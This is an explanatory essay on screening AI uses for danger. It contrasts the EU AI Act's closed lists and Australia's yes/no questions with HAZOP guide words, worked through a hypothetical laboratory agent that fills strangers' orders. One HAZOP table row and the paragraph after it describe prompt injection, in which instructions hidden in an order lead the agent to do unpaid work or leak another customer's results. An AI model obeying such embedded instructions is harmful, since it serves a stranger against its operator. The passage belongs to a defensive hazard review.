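# Open Questions and Fixed Lists in Screening for Dangerous Uses of AI

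## What a screen has to do, and two ways to build one

Screening is the first decision on whether a proposed activity needs close review before it goes ahead. A reviewer makes this decision from a short description, before any full risk assessment. Hospitals screen people for disease, planning authorities screen roads and dams for environmental harm, and organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence now screen its uses. A *use* is a particular AI system put to a particular purpose in a particular setting. If the same language model drafts newsletters in one office and operates machinery in another, those are two uses. A *hazard* is a feature of a use that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has happened.

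Suppose a contract laboratory, which runs tests and experiments for outside customers for a fee, puts an AI agent (software built on a language model that carries out long tasks by operating other programs) in charge of its order desk. Customers, mostly strangers, send orders in ordinary language and can write whatever they like. The agent works out which procedures an order calls for, checks the stockroom, buys missing materials on the laboratory's account, books time on the instruments, runs them, and sends back the results with a bill. Staff maintain the machines and step in when the agent reports a problem, but nobody reads each order before work starts. The laboratory's managers have to decide whether to treat the agent as an ordinary software purchase or examine it more closely.

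Reviewers screen cases because they can't examine every one closely. Screening is the first stage of environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects that many countries require before construction. According to the *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002), a teaching text from the United Nations Environment Programme, reviewers can screen most proposals in an hour or less, and only a limited number, usually major projects, warrant the full study. Besides requiring a full study or none, the manual allows for a smaller assessment, or for further study to find out how much assessment the proposal needs.

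The same reasoning appears in the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026), an Australian government tool with seven yes/no questions about a proposed AI use. The Centre wants organisations to answer them before, not instead of, a comprehensive risk assessment, so that minor uses don't overwhelm the people who govern AI use. The tool has no scores or automatic outcomes, but a single yes means the use may need stricter controls.

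### Two errors

A screen fails when it passes a dangerous use (a *miss*) or flags a harmless one (a *false alarm*). A miss may lead to harm. False alarms waste time and cause delays, and enough of them will lead people to stop taking flags seriously.

Even a careful reviewer can't eliminate both errors, because the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) places each case on a scale of how strongly the evidence suggests the condition. Cases with the condition tend to score higher than those without it, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to set a cutoff within the overlap. In the paper's illustration, a radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5 per cent finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2 per cent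 raises those numbers to 95 and 50.

At those same rates, if an organisation screens 1,000 proposed AI uses and 20 are dangerous, the stricter threshold catches 16 of them and produces 196 false alarms. The more lenient threshold catches 19 and produces 490. That is 98 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so the lenient threshold is better only if one miss is worse than 98 unneeded reviews. If 200 of the 1,000 were dangerous, there would be only 8 extra false alarms per extra catch. This is why Swets and colleagues say the best threshold depends on both how common the condition is and how bad each kind of error is. Dangerous uses of AI are presumably rare, which favours a stricter threshold, but a few of them could be very bad, which favours a more lenient one.

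Where a reviewer draws the line is a separate matter from how well the reviewer can tell dangerous from harmless. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the point with two people taking a memory test. One correctly recognises 84 per cent of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16 per cent of new ones. The other scores 98 and 50 per cent. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84 per cent of the time and the second only 74. Yet their memories are equally good by the standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

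d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Both people score about 2, but the second is more willing to answer "old". Screening methods can differ in the same way. If reviewers catch more dangerous uses with one method, it may make them better at telling dangerous uses from harmless ones, or it may only make them more willing to flag things. We need to compare false alarms as well to know which.

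The Australian tool seems to flag uses readily. The National AI Centre gives a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings as its example of a use needing less attention. If that chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model and takes customers' names and phone numbers, it gets a yes on question 1, which covers personal information, and on question 7, which covers systems built on general-purpose models. It probably gets a third yes for talking to users with some freedom. The laboratory's agent gets the same yeses, plus one on question 3, whose examples include agents that act across multiple systems. One yes is enough for a flag, so the tool flags both uses and will flag almost anything else built on a language model. The Centre may have chosen this low threshold deliberately, since it leaves the next step to the organisation's own judgement and invites it to adapt the questions.

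### Fixed answers and open ones

An *enumerated list* is a fixed written set of uses, biological agents or effects, and the reviewer flags whatever matches an entry. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on one. An *open question*, such as "what happens if this output is late?", has no preset answers. Chemical engineers ask such questions in HAZOP, a method for examining a plant design part by part. A *closed question* has preset answers, as in "is the system used in hiring?"

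The two methods differ in whether somebody fixed the possible answers before the reviewer saw the case. By that test, yes-or-no questions belong with the list, not with open questions. A reviewer will flag exactly the same uses whether the screen asks "is the system used in hiring?" or lists "systems used in hiring", and adding question marks turns any list into a questionnaire. In either form, the reviewer cannot record a hazard that the author left out.

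Some questions are closed in form but still require open-ended thinking. IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reproduces 17 yes/no questions that the European Commission suggested for screening construction projects. One is whether many people will be affected, and another is whether the effect will be unusual in the area or particularly complex. To answer the second, the reviewer first has to work out what the effect will be, without a list of possibilities to choose from. "Could this system cause serious harm?" is a more extreme example of the same problem. It therefore helps to check how much unscripted thinking a yes/no question requires before the reviewer can answer it.

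Giving people a fixed list of answers can change what they report. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked people what they most want from a job, with and without a list of answers. When respondents were shown a card with five answers, all but 1 per cent picked one of them. When respondents were asked without the card, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that was not on it. In case the card had been badly written, the experimenters rebuilt it from the answers people had volunteered, but the new card still covered only 58 per cent of the open answers.

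Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment in which interviewers asked voters, after the 2008 American presidential election, which one issue had mattered most to them. Some voters heard five options and were free to name something else, and 8 per cent did. Among those who heard no options, 43 per cent named an issue that was not one of the five. Adding "anything else?" to the end of a checklist may therefore miss answers that an open question would catch.

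These answers are opinions, so a voter who says "the economy" hasn't overlooked a hazard. Kalton and Schuman also report indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones. The only finding that carries over to screening is that people who see a list mostly answer from it.

Open invitations create work for whoever has to sort the answers. Salganik, in *Wiki surveys*, describes a project in which the New York City Mayor's Office offered residents 25 ideas for a greener city, asked them to choose between pairs, and let them add their own. They added 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents, but an official idea was more than four times as likely to reach the top ten, since 2 of the office's 25 did so compared with 8 of the residents' 464. The residents supplied ideas the office didn't have, along with several hundred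 others that somebody had to sort through. Salganik thinks closed questions came to dominate survey research because they are much easier to process, though nobody had shown that they measure better.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a court later decides what reasonable care required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. Rules typically take more resources to create, while standards tend to take more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who judges what they did.

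A little algebra shows when each is cheaper. Let a rule cost R to write and r to apply to one case, and let a standard cost S to write and s to apply, with R larger than S and s larger than r. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a list takes 400 hours to write and ten minutes to apply to each case, while a set of open questions takes 20 hours to write and four hours to apply. The list takes less time overall after about 100 cases. Software for sorting job applications will come up that often before long, but if an agent that fills strangers' laboratory orders does not, most of the effort spent carefully drafting its entry would be wasted. Open questions therefore suit rare conduct. They also suit varied conduct, which spreads the cases over many entries and leaves few for each.

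Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. The laboratory's managers could look their agent up on a list before spending any money, but they could only guess how a review panel would judge it. A clear line also helps people who want to stay just short of it. UNEP gives the example of a developer who builds a major road in 19-kilometre sections because assessment becomes compulsory at 20. Case-by-case judgement can be exploited in other ways. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies allowed to choose how they measure risk pick a method that puts their systems in a lower class.

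Kaplow also distinguishes timing from complexity. A rule can be long and intricate and a standard can be one sentence, so a fixed list remains a fixed list even with a thousand entries. Adding detail can reduce false alarms by narrowing entries that cover too much, or reduce misses by broadening entries that cover too little, but only for cases the drafters anticipated.

The legal analogy is imperfect in one respect. A court applies a standard after the driver has driven, when the consequences are often known. A screening reviewer answers an open question after a list would have been written but before the use begins, and so knows the particular case but not its outcome. The reviewer may have little information to work with. UNEP notes that case-by-case screening requires a lot of information about a project's surroundings, often more than anyone has at such an early stage.

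Environmental law mostly allows both fixed lists and case-by-case judgement. For a large class of projects, the European directive quoted by Ireland's Department of Housing lets each member state decide whether a project needs an assessment by examining it individually or by applying thresholds and criteria. UNEP recommends lists for most proposals, individual judgement for those near a threshold or with unclear effects, and a longer preliminary study for some others, including those that involve a new technology.

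This suggests that reviewers who work from a list should reach the same decision on the same case, which UNEP treats as a requirement of good screening, but should miss *novel hazards*, meaning hazards that the list or guidance did not describe at the time. Reviewers who work from open questions should catch more novel hazards but agree with each other less often. This is a plausible guess from the form of the two methods, and either half could be wrong. List entries need interpreting, and two careful reviewers might disagree about whether the laboratory's agent acts "autonomously at scale", the wording of question 3 in the Australian tool. Reviewers answering open questions find only the hazards they happen to think of. Pew Research Center reports that respondents who have just heard closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the same points when an open question follows.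 Reviewers who know the standard lists by heart may likewise answer open questions with the familiar hazards.

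## Matching a use against a list: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, screens AI uses mainly by matching them against a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. Some practices are illegal. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name) must meet requirements for documentation, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters. Some other systems are subject only to transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the rest have almost no requirements.

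To find a system's level, a provider works through these questions in order:

1. Is it an AI system, and does the Act apply to it? An AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, also has the exclusions. The Act does not apply to purely military systems, or to systems that somebody developed and put into service solely for scientific research.
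2. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? It bans nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, harmful manipulation, and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet.
3. Does the system fall under Annex I, a list of EU product laws on things like medical devices? A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass a third-party assessment.
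4. Does it match a use in Annex III? This annex has eight areas, which Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under each heading stands a short list of particular uses, and only those uses count.
5. Does an exemption in Article 6(3) take it out of Annex III again? The system must meet at least one of four conditions. It performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in how people have been deciding, or does preparatory work for an assessment.
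6. Does it profile people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person? If so, the exemption is void and the system is high-risk after all.

Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* points out that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its purpose matches no listed use. A reviewer who finds no match can't classify the system as high-risk just because it looks dangerous.

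### Where judgement comes in

The entries are short, and applying them takes a lot of interpretation. The Commission, the EU's executive, missed a February deadline and published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), counts over 130 pages of examples. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

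A system's classification depends heavily on its *intended purpose*. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a reviewer determines this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, terms of service and technical documentation. By definition, it excludes foreseeable misuse. Two copies of the same software can therefore be classified at different risk levels because two companies described them differently. Providers make the assessment themselves, under the supervision of national authorities, so the first person to apply the list usually has a reason to want a particular answer.

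If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the marketing contradicts it. A customer who puts a general system to a listed use may take on the provider's duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Like the Australian tool's question about general-purpose models, the Commission's approach could cover a great many products. But under the EU Act, a provider can avoid the high-risk classification without changing the model, by clearly excluding hiring, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses in every document.

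The Commission assesses systems made of several parts as a whole, including groups of AI agents that work together. Suppose a recruiter uses one agent to read CVs, another to rank the candidates and another to book interviews. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the booking agent could fall outside the high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. Without such a rule, companies could split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, like the developer who built a road in 19-kilometre sections.

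European Union legislators have already rewritten the definition of *safety component* in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They acknowledged that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked covering too many systems. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Legislators excluded systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

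Some cases are still easy to classify. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, the Commission's examples include a system that monitors gas in explosive environments, which is a safety component, and one that recommends music in a connected toy, which isn't. Software that saves electricity by deciding when to run a ventilation fan would be harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but whether the exclusion covers it depends on the open question of what happens when it fails.

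The exemption for a *narrow procedural task* raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A tool that sorts job applications by vacancy also looks procedural, but one that sorts them by whether the applicant has the right degree has begun to select candidates. A reviewer has to draw a line between the two. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises reading the exemptions narrowly, and quotes the Commission's view that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification simply by requiring human involvement.

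Profiling probably rules out much of what is left of the exemption, since most of Annex III concerns decisions about individuals. Modulos, which sells compliance software, thinks the draft's presumption of profiling effectively removes the exemption for educational systems that steer a learner's path. Providers who rely on an exemption must still document their reasoning and register the system, although the 2026 amendments shortened the registration form.

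### The laboratory's agent

The agent that runs the contract laboratory's order desk is clearly an AI system, but the Act's exclusion for scientific research might cover it. Some of the customers are presumably doing research. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, though, because the agent also buys stock, sends bills and runs whatever tests people pay for, and if the laboratory adapted a commercial product, the agent wasn't developed specifically for science. If a court read the exclusion more broadly, none of the Act, including its prohibitions, would apply to a system that carries out experiments for strangers.

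None of the nine prohibitions fits, and neither does Annex I, which requires the agent to be a component of a listed product. The agent is order-handling software that works with many instruments but isn't part of any of them. The answer could change if a manufacturer built the same agent into a single machine, because a mistake such as heating the wrong mixture could injure the staff, and a component that can fail in that way can count as a safety component. Even then, the Act's high-risk requirements wouldn't apply directly, because the amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where they don't. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into machinery law, and these will apply by August 2028.

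None of the eight areas in Annex III covers laboratory work, so running experiments to a stranger's specification would not make the agent high-risk. It would become high-risk if the managers let it assign shifts according to how each technician performs, because that use falls under the employment area and would probably involve profiling people as well.

A vendor's advertising could have the same effect. If the laboratory bought the agent from a company that advertises it for any business task and has not consistently excluded the uses in Annex III, the system is high-risk under the Commission's draft. All the legal duties would then apply, only because another customer might use the product to sort CVs. The same agent would not be flagged if the vendor sold it only for laboratory orders.

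The Act would most likely require that customers be told they are dealing with a machine, but impose no high-risk duties. Other laws still cover chemicals, pathogens and workplace safety, and the Act has separate rules, detailed in a Code of Practice, for the general-purpose models that such agents run on. But as a screen for this use, the list misses what would probably worry the managers most, which is that strangers' orders go through without anyone reading them.

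### Adding to the list

Misses of this kind would matter less if somebody could add new uses quickly. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by *delegated act*, a rule it makes under powers lent by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either of them can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the system must be intended for use in one of the areas already in Annex III, and its risk must be at least equal to that of the uses already there. Regulation 2026/1744 changed neither condition. The Commission can therefore add uses inside the eight areas, but adding a ninth area or a new prohibition requires legislation.

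The Commission must also review both lists once a year. Under the European Commission's *Article 112* text, it has to evaluate the area headings only by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. So if agents like the laboratory's began to cause harm tomorrow, the Commission would not have to consider a new heading for another twenty months, and adding one would then require a new law. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. Legislators can move faster, but the schedule does not require them to.

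The European Commission published the first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. Officials consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The database draws largely on news coverage, and the sample ran from January 2024 to May 2025.

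Officials excluded almost half of the incidents because they were outside the Act's scope or covered by other EU law, and selected around 30 per cent for closer study. About a third of those, which works out to roughly 380 incidents, concerned the areas in Annex III. A "considerable number" of these fell under one of the annex's eight headings but didn't clearly match any use listed there. Many were political disinformation campaigns, which fit the heading that covers democratic processes but don't resemble any of the uses listed under it.

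This is direct evidence that a list can miss harms even in the fields its authors had in mind. It's hard to say how many, because the Commission gives no exact proportions and often worked from only a short summary. The count also leaves out harms in fields the authors never thought of. The review did not cover the headings of the eight areas, so an incident outside them could get close study only as a candidate for prohibition.

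Two of the gaps raised in the consultation show how much the headings matter. Annex III covers AI in life and health insurance but does not mention car insurance. Car insurance falls under the essential services heading, so the Commission could presumably add it by delegated act. Chatbots that offer emotional support are harder to place. Some count as medical devices, and some fall under biometrics because they read users' emotions, but the Commission found that most would match no listed use, and they have no obvious heading. The Commission decided to monitor both gaps.

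The Commission wants a "demonstrable and comparable risk" before it adds a use, and novelty or public concern is not enough. The legal criteria include the potential extent of harm, but when officials sorted the incidents, they left out those that were only hypothetical. This keeps speculation out of the law, but it also means that a new hazard will usually have to hurt someone and be reported in the news before the review detects it.

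The review led to no change in Annex III. Many member states thought it too early to amend a list that nobody had yet had to apply, and the Omnibus has since put off the day when anybody must:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
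| Prohibition on AI that makes non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

Part of the reason is that the technical standards on how providers should comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. They had published only one standard by then.

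### How long the ninth prohibition took

Legislators have so far added one prohibition to Article 5. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The original eight prohibitions did not cover these systems, although the harm was severe and familiar. The closest were the bans on manipulating people and on exploiting their vulnerabilities. In its review, the European Commission concluded that neither applied, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

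The Commission doesn't say when the first such harm occurred, so only a minimum delay can be calculated. It found these images among incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, 35 months after that period began and 18 months after it ended. The true delay is almost certainly longer, since officials chose January 2024 because negotiations on the Act had just finished, not because the images first appeared then.

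Legislating took less than half of those 18 months. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, under eight months later. They then allowed almost five months before the prohibition applied. They were in a hurry because they also had to postpone the high-risk rules before those started to apply on 2 August. The ninth prohibition was therefore part of a bill that had to pass anyway. The next gap in Article 5 may take longer to close if there is no such bill to include it in.

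The annual review contributed little to the new prohibition. When officials consulted the member states on 13 May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the prohibitions. On 13 May 2026, the Council promised by letter to approve the text containing the new prohibition, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The review came out a week after that letter, and in it the Commission noted a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis.

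The new entry isn't simple to match a use against. The European Union prohibits a provider from selling a system that is meant to produce such material. It also prohibits selling one where such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The second prohibition is close to an outcome-based definition, which flags an activity by the harm it could produce. It will cover image generators that nobody built for this purpose and tools that don't exist yet, but somebody has to decide which outcomes were foreseeable and which safeguards were adequate. A very long recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, explains what counts, including that brightening an existing image doesn't.

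### For and against a closed list

High-risk status brings costly duties, and breaking them can bring fines, so a company should be able to find out before it builds a product whether it will face them. A closed list makes this possible, which is the advantage Kaplow saw in rules. A list also spares companies whose products are not on it. In a passage that Modulos quotes, the Commission calls Annex III "an exhaustive list" meant to avoid unnecessary burdens for most of the systems in its areas. Another argument for a closed list is equal treatment. Two companies with the same product should have the same duties in Lisbon and in Helsinki, and a national authority should not be able to call a product high-risk out of dislike for the company that makes it.

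Each of these is weaker in practice than on paper. Certainty is limited when the Commission needs over 130 pages of examples and legislators have to rewrite a central definition before the high-risk rules apply. The burden is proportionate only if the listed uses are the dangerous ones, but the list misses the laboratory's agent and covers an ordinary program that ranks job applicants. The Act gives equal treatment to equal descriptions, so two vendors of identical agents can have different duties because one described more ambitious uses in its brochure. Researchers have tested whether people who read the same description put it in the same class.

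The remaining objection is that the drafters could not list uses they had not thought of, and the 2026 amendments did little to fix this for high-risk uses. The same package does include a catch-all, but it is in the codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code helps determine which body is competent to assess a system, but does not affect whether the system is high-risk.

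A catch-all in Annex III itself would be harder to defend. A provider could then be fined over a use that no entry described, because an official considered it dangerous. That seems a good reason to keep the list closed while a match triggers legal duties. It is a much weaker reason for an organisation screening its own plans, where a flag takes a few hours of somebody's time and carries no fine. The laboratory's managers can take "no match" as an answer about their duties under the Act and still go through the agent's work step by step, asking what happens if it gets an order wrong.

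## Questioning a design part by part: HAZOP and its use on AI

Chemical engineers use a procedure called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to examine a design part by part. A team asks how each part or step might do something other than what its designers intended, and what would happen if it did. A short list of *guide words*, such as "no", "more" and "late", prompts the questions.

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed HAZOP in the 1960s. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces it to the design of a phenol plant in 1964. Chemical plants were growing quickly at the time, and some of ICI's new ones did badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of startup. The engineers adapted method study, a way of improving factory work by challenging each step of a job,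 and tested the finished procedure on a boiler plant in 1968. Many more companies adopted it after 1974, when an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people.

ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, adds that ICI had reviewed its earlier safety checks and concluded that their quality depended too much on who was in the team. HAZOP's inventors therefore wanted the consistency a list usually gives, but nobody could have listed everything that might go wrong in plants of a new size.

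### The procedure

The general guide to the method is an international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The steps are much as they were in the first edition, IEC (2001):

1. Divide the system into parts small enough that the team can state what each one is for. A part can be a pipe, an electronic signal, a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract.
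2. State the part's *design intent*, meaning what its designers want it to do, and break this down into properties such as flow and temperature. Process engineers call these parameters. For a step in a procedure, they might be the input, its source, the activity and the output.
3. Apply a guide word to a property. "More" applied to temperature gives "higher temperature". If no credible deviation results, move on.
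4. For each credible deviation, work backwards to its causes and forwards to its consequences.
5. Record the safeguards that already exist. The team records the hazard even if a safeguard seems to deal with it.
6. Agree on an action, and name somebody to carry it out.
7. Repeat for every guide word, every property and every part.

The standard has seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. The examples below follow the ones IEC gave in 2001 for chemical plants and electronic control systems.

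| Guide word | Meaning | In a chemical plant | In a control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No flow | No signal arrives |
| More | A larger quantity | Higher temperature | Data arrive too fast |
| Less | A smaller quantity | Lower temperature | Data arrive too slowly |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Impurities | A spurious extra signal |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | An incomplete transfer of fluid | An incomplete signal |
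| Reverse | The opposite happens | Backward flow | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The wrong material | An incorrect signal |
| Early, late | Wrong by the clock | Cooling starts at the wrong time | A signal arrives at the wrong time |
| Before, after | Wrong place in a sequence | Heating comes before mixing | Signals arrive out of order |

The Ministry of Defence illustrates the method with a ship taking on fuel from a tanker at sea. The team applies "no" to the flow of fuel and asks what could stop it. Somebody might have left the valve at the pump's inlet closed, in which case the pump would run dry, break, leak and perhaps start a fire. The only safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button, so the team recommends an automatic cut-out. Applying "reverse", the team finds that fuel could siphon back out when somebody disconnects the hose,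 so it recommends a non-return valve.

The guide words are fixed, but they prompt open questions. Because its members know about pumps and hoses, the team thinks of fires and spills, which the words "no" and "reverse" don't name.

In 2001 the IEC recommended that a HAZOP team have at least four members and rarely more than seven. The team always needs someone to represent the designers and someone to represent the users. Other specialists join as needed, a recorder takes notes, and the leader should have no close ties to the project.

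### How the work multiplies

The number of questions is

parts × properties × guide words

The agent that runs the contract laboratory's order desk works in seven steps. It reads an order, chooses procedures, checks the stockroom, buys materials, books instruments, runs them, and sends out results with a bill. Applying all eleven guide words to four properties of each step gives 7 × 4 × 11 = 308 questions. At five minutes each, they would take almost 26 hours. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend meeting for only half of each day, because people tire and do much poorer work in the afternoon. The laboratory would therefore need eight mornings of three and a half hours, and a team of five would spend about 128 hours in total. Dividing each step in two would double the number of questions and the hours spent on them.

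In practice the leader usually picks the combinations that make sense before the first meeting. If the leader drops two-thirds of them, the study takes three mornings. The drawback is that one person decides which questions the team won't ask.

Even three mornings is far too long for a screen. The IEC recommends simpler techniques such as checklists for the early stages of a project, when little information exists, and in 2001 it said the best time for a HAZOP is just before the design is final. A full study therefore belongs after screening. For screening, a reviewer can use the guide words more coarsely, applying five of them to each of the agent's seven steps without splitting the steps into properties. This gives 35 questions and takes about three hours, which is still slow for a restaurant chatbot but reasonable for an agent that runs experiments unattended.

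### The laboratory's agent

Here are five of those 35 questions, answered as the laboratory's managers might answer them:

| Guide word and step | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well as: reading the order | The order contains instructions to the agent besides a request for work | The customer wrote them, or pasted in text that contains them | The agent does unpaid work or reveals another customer's results | None | Limit what any order can make the agent do |
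| Other than: choosing procedures | The agent picks a procedure the customer didn't mean | Ambiguous wording | Useless results, or a reaction between materials that should stay apart | None, since nobody reads the order | Have a person approve any procedure new to the laboratory |
| More: buying materials | The agent buys far more than the job needs | It misreads a unit, or repeats an order that it thinks failed | Wasted money, and more flammable stock than the storeroom can safely hold | None | Cap quantities and spending |
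| Late: booking instruments | A sample waits too long between two machines | An earlier job overran | The sample spoils or becomes unsafe to handle | Staff step in, but only if the agent reports it | Alert staff automatically after a set time |
| No: running instruments | Staff get no report of a fault | The agent doesn't recognise the fault | The run continues with nobody watching | The machine's own cut-outs | Send machine alarms straight to staff |

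In four of the five rows, the laboratory has no safeguard that works independently of the agent. That should be reason enough for the managers to examine the agent more closely, even though it matches none of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

The table makes the method look easier than it is. A team that didn't know language models can follow instructions hidden in an order might take the guide word "as well as" to mean a customer asking for two tests at once, and write down something harmless. People can use a guide word to decide where to look, but what they find depends on what they know.

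A reviewer can also find deviations in any system. The restaurant chatbot might book ten tables instead of one, or confirm a booking too late. If reviewers flagged a system for any credible deviation, they would flag every system. They still have to judge how bad each consequence is, and the guide words don't help with that. Some teams rank deviations by likelihood and severity, which gives the screen a threshold, but reviewers can disagree about the rankings too.

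### A fixed list of ways to deviate

The guide words are also a fixed list, but they list ways things can depart from a plan rather than hazards, so they go out of date much more slowly. The seven basic words in the 2016 standard are the same as in 2001. "Other than" applies to an AI agent as well as to a boiler, whereas a list of dangerous equipment from 1968 would not include AI agents.

Crawley gives an example of how specific the results can be. In 1984 a team studied the drilling operations planned for Clyde, an oil platform. Using the guide word "as well as", the team found that the pipework for venting gas from shallow rock would erode at its bends. It also found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that separates gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. In 2010, on the Deepwater Horizon rig, gas blew out the seal in a similar vessel and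 escaped into the drilling area. Crawley thinks that making the changes to both the pipework and the seal there could have reduced the damage. Because Crawley chose this case after the disaster, it shows that a team can find such a hazard but not how often teams do. Measuring that takes experiments that compare methods.

A fixed set of words should also make reviewers more consistent in what they ask. ICI wanted good reviews to depend less on who was in the room, but decades later the IEC still wrote that success depends greatly on the ability of the leader and the knowledge of the team. Teams that ask the same questions may still find different hazards, and researchers have tested this by giving several teams the same ammonia plant to review.

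The guide words fit AI less well than they fit pipes. They cover most of what can happen to a flow, which can be too high, too low, backwards or absent. But a language model's answer can be wrong in countless ways, and nearly all of them fall under "other than", which then prompts little more than the question "what if the answer is wrong?" The examples in the 2001 standard could also mislead. IEC called "reverse" normally irrelevant to control systems. But an AI agent could well refund a customer it should bill, or release an order it should hold, and a study leader who had dropped "reverse" on this advice would miss both errors.

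IEC allows extra guide words if the team agrees on them before it starts. In the 2001 edition, it warned that overly specific words can limit discussion and overly general ones may leave it unfocused. "Persuaded" or "impersonated" might be worth adding for an agent that deals with strangers. But each addition makes the list more like a list of known hazards, and so more likely to go out of date.

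### What the guide words don't reach

A team considers one deviation at a time, but some accidents happen only through a combination of two or more. The agent's 308 combinations can form as many as 47,278 pairs (308 × 307 ÷ 2), and reviewing them at five minutes a pair would take the team more than a thousand mornings.

Crawley describes such an accident on an offshore platform where two water tanks shared a vent pipe. The flow into one tank had roughly doubled over five years, and the crew had come to rely on its overflow to control the level. During an upset, the overflow could not carry all the water, and some entered the vent, where the pipe's slope let it collect and block the air. When the flow into the tank stopped, the tank collapsed under the vacuum. Investigators explained the collapse only after applying guide words to drawings of the whole arrangement. They already knew that a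 tank had collapsed, and Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably not have found the problem.

The usual remedy is to follow a HAZOP with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from one bad outcome and traces which combinations of failures could produce it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) pairs the two methods for systems that contain machine learning. The pairing works only for outcomes somebody has already thought of, because a fault tree needs an outcome to start from.

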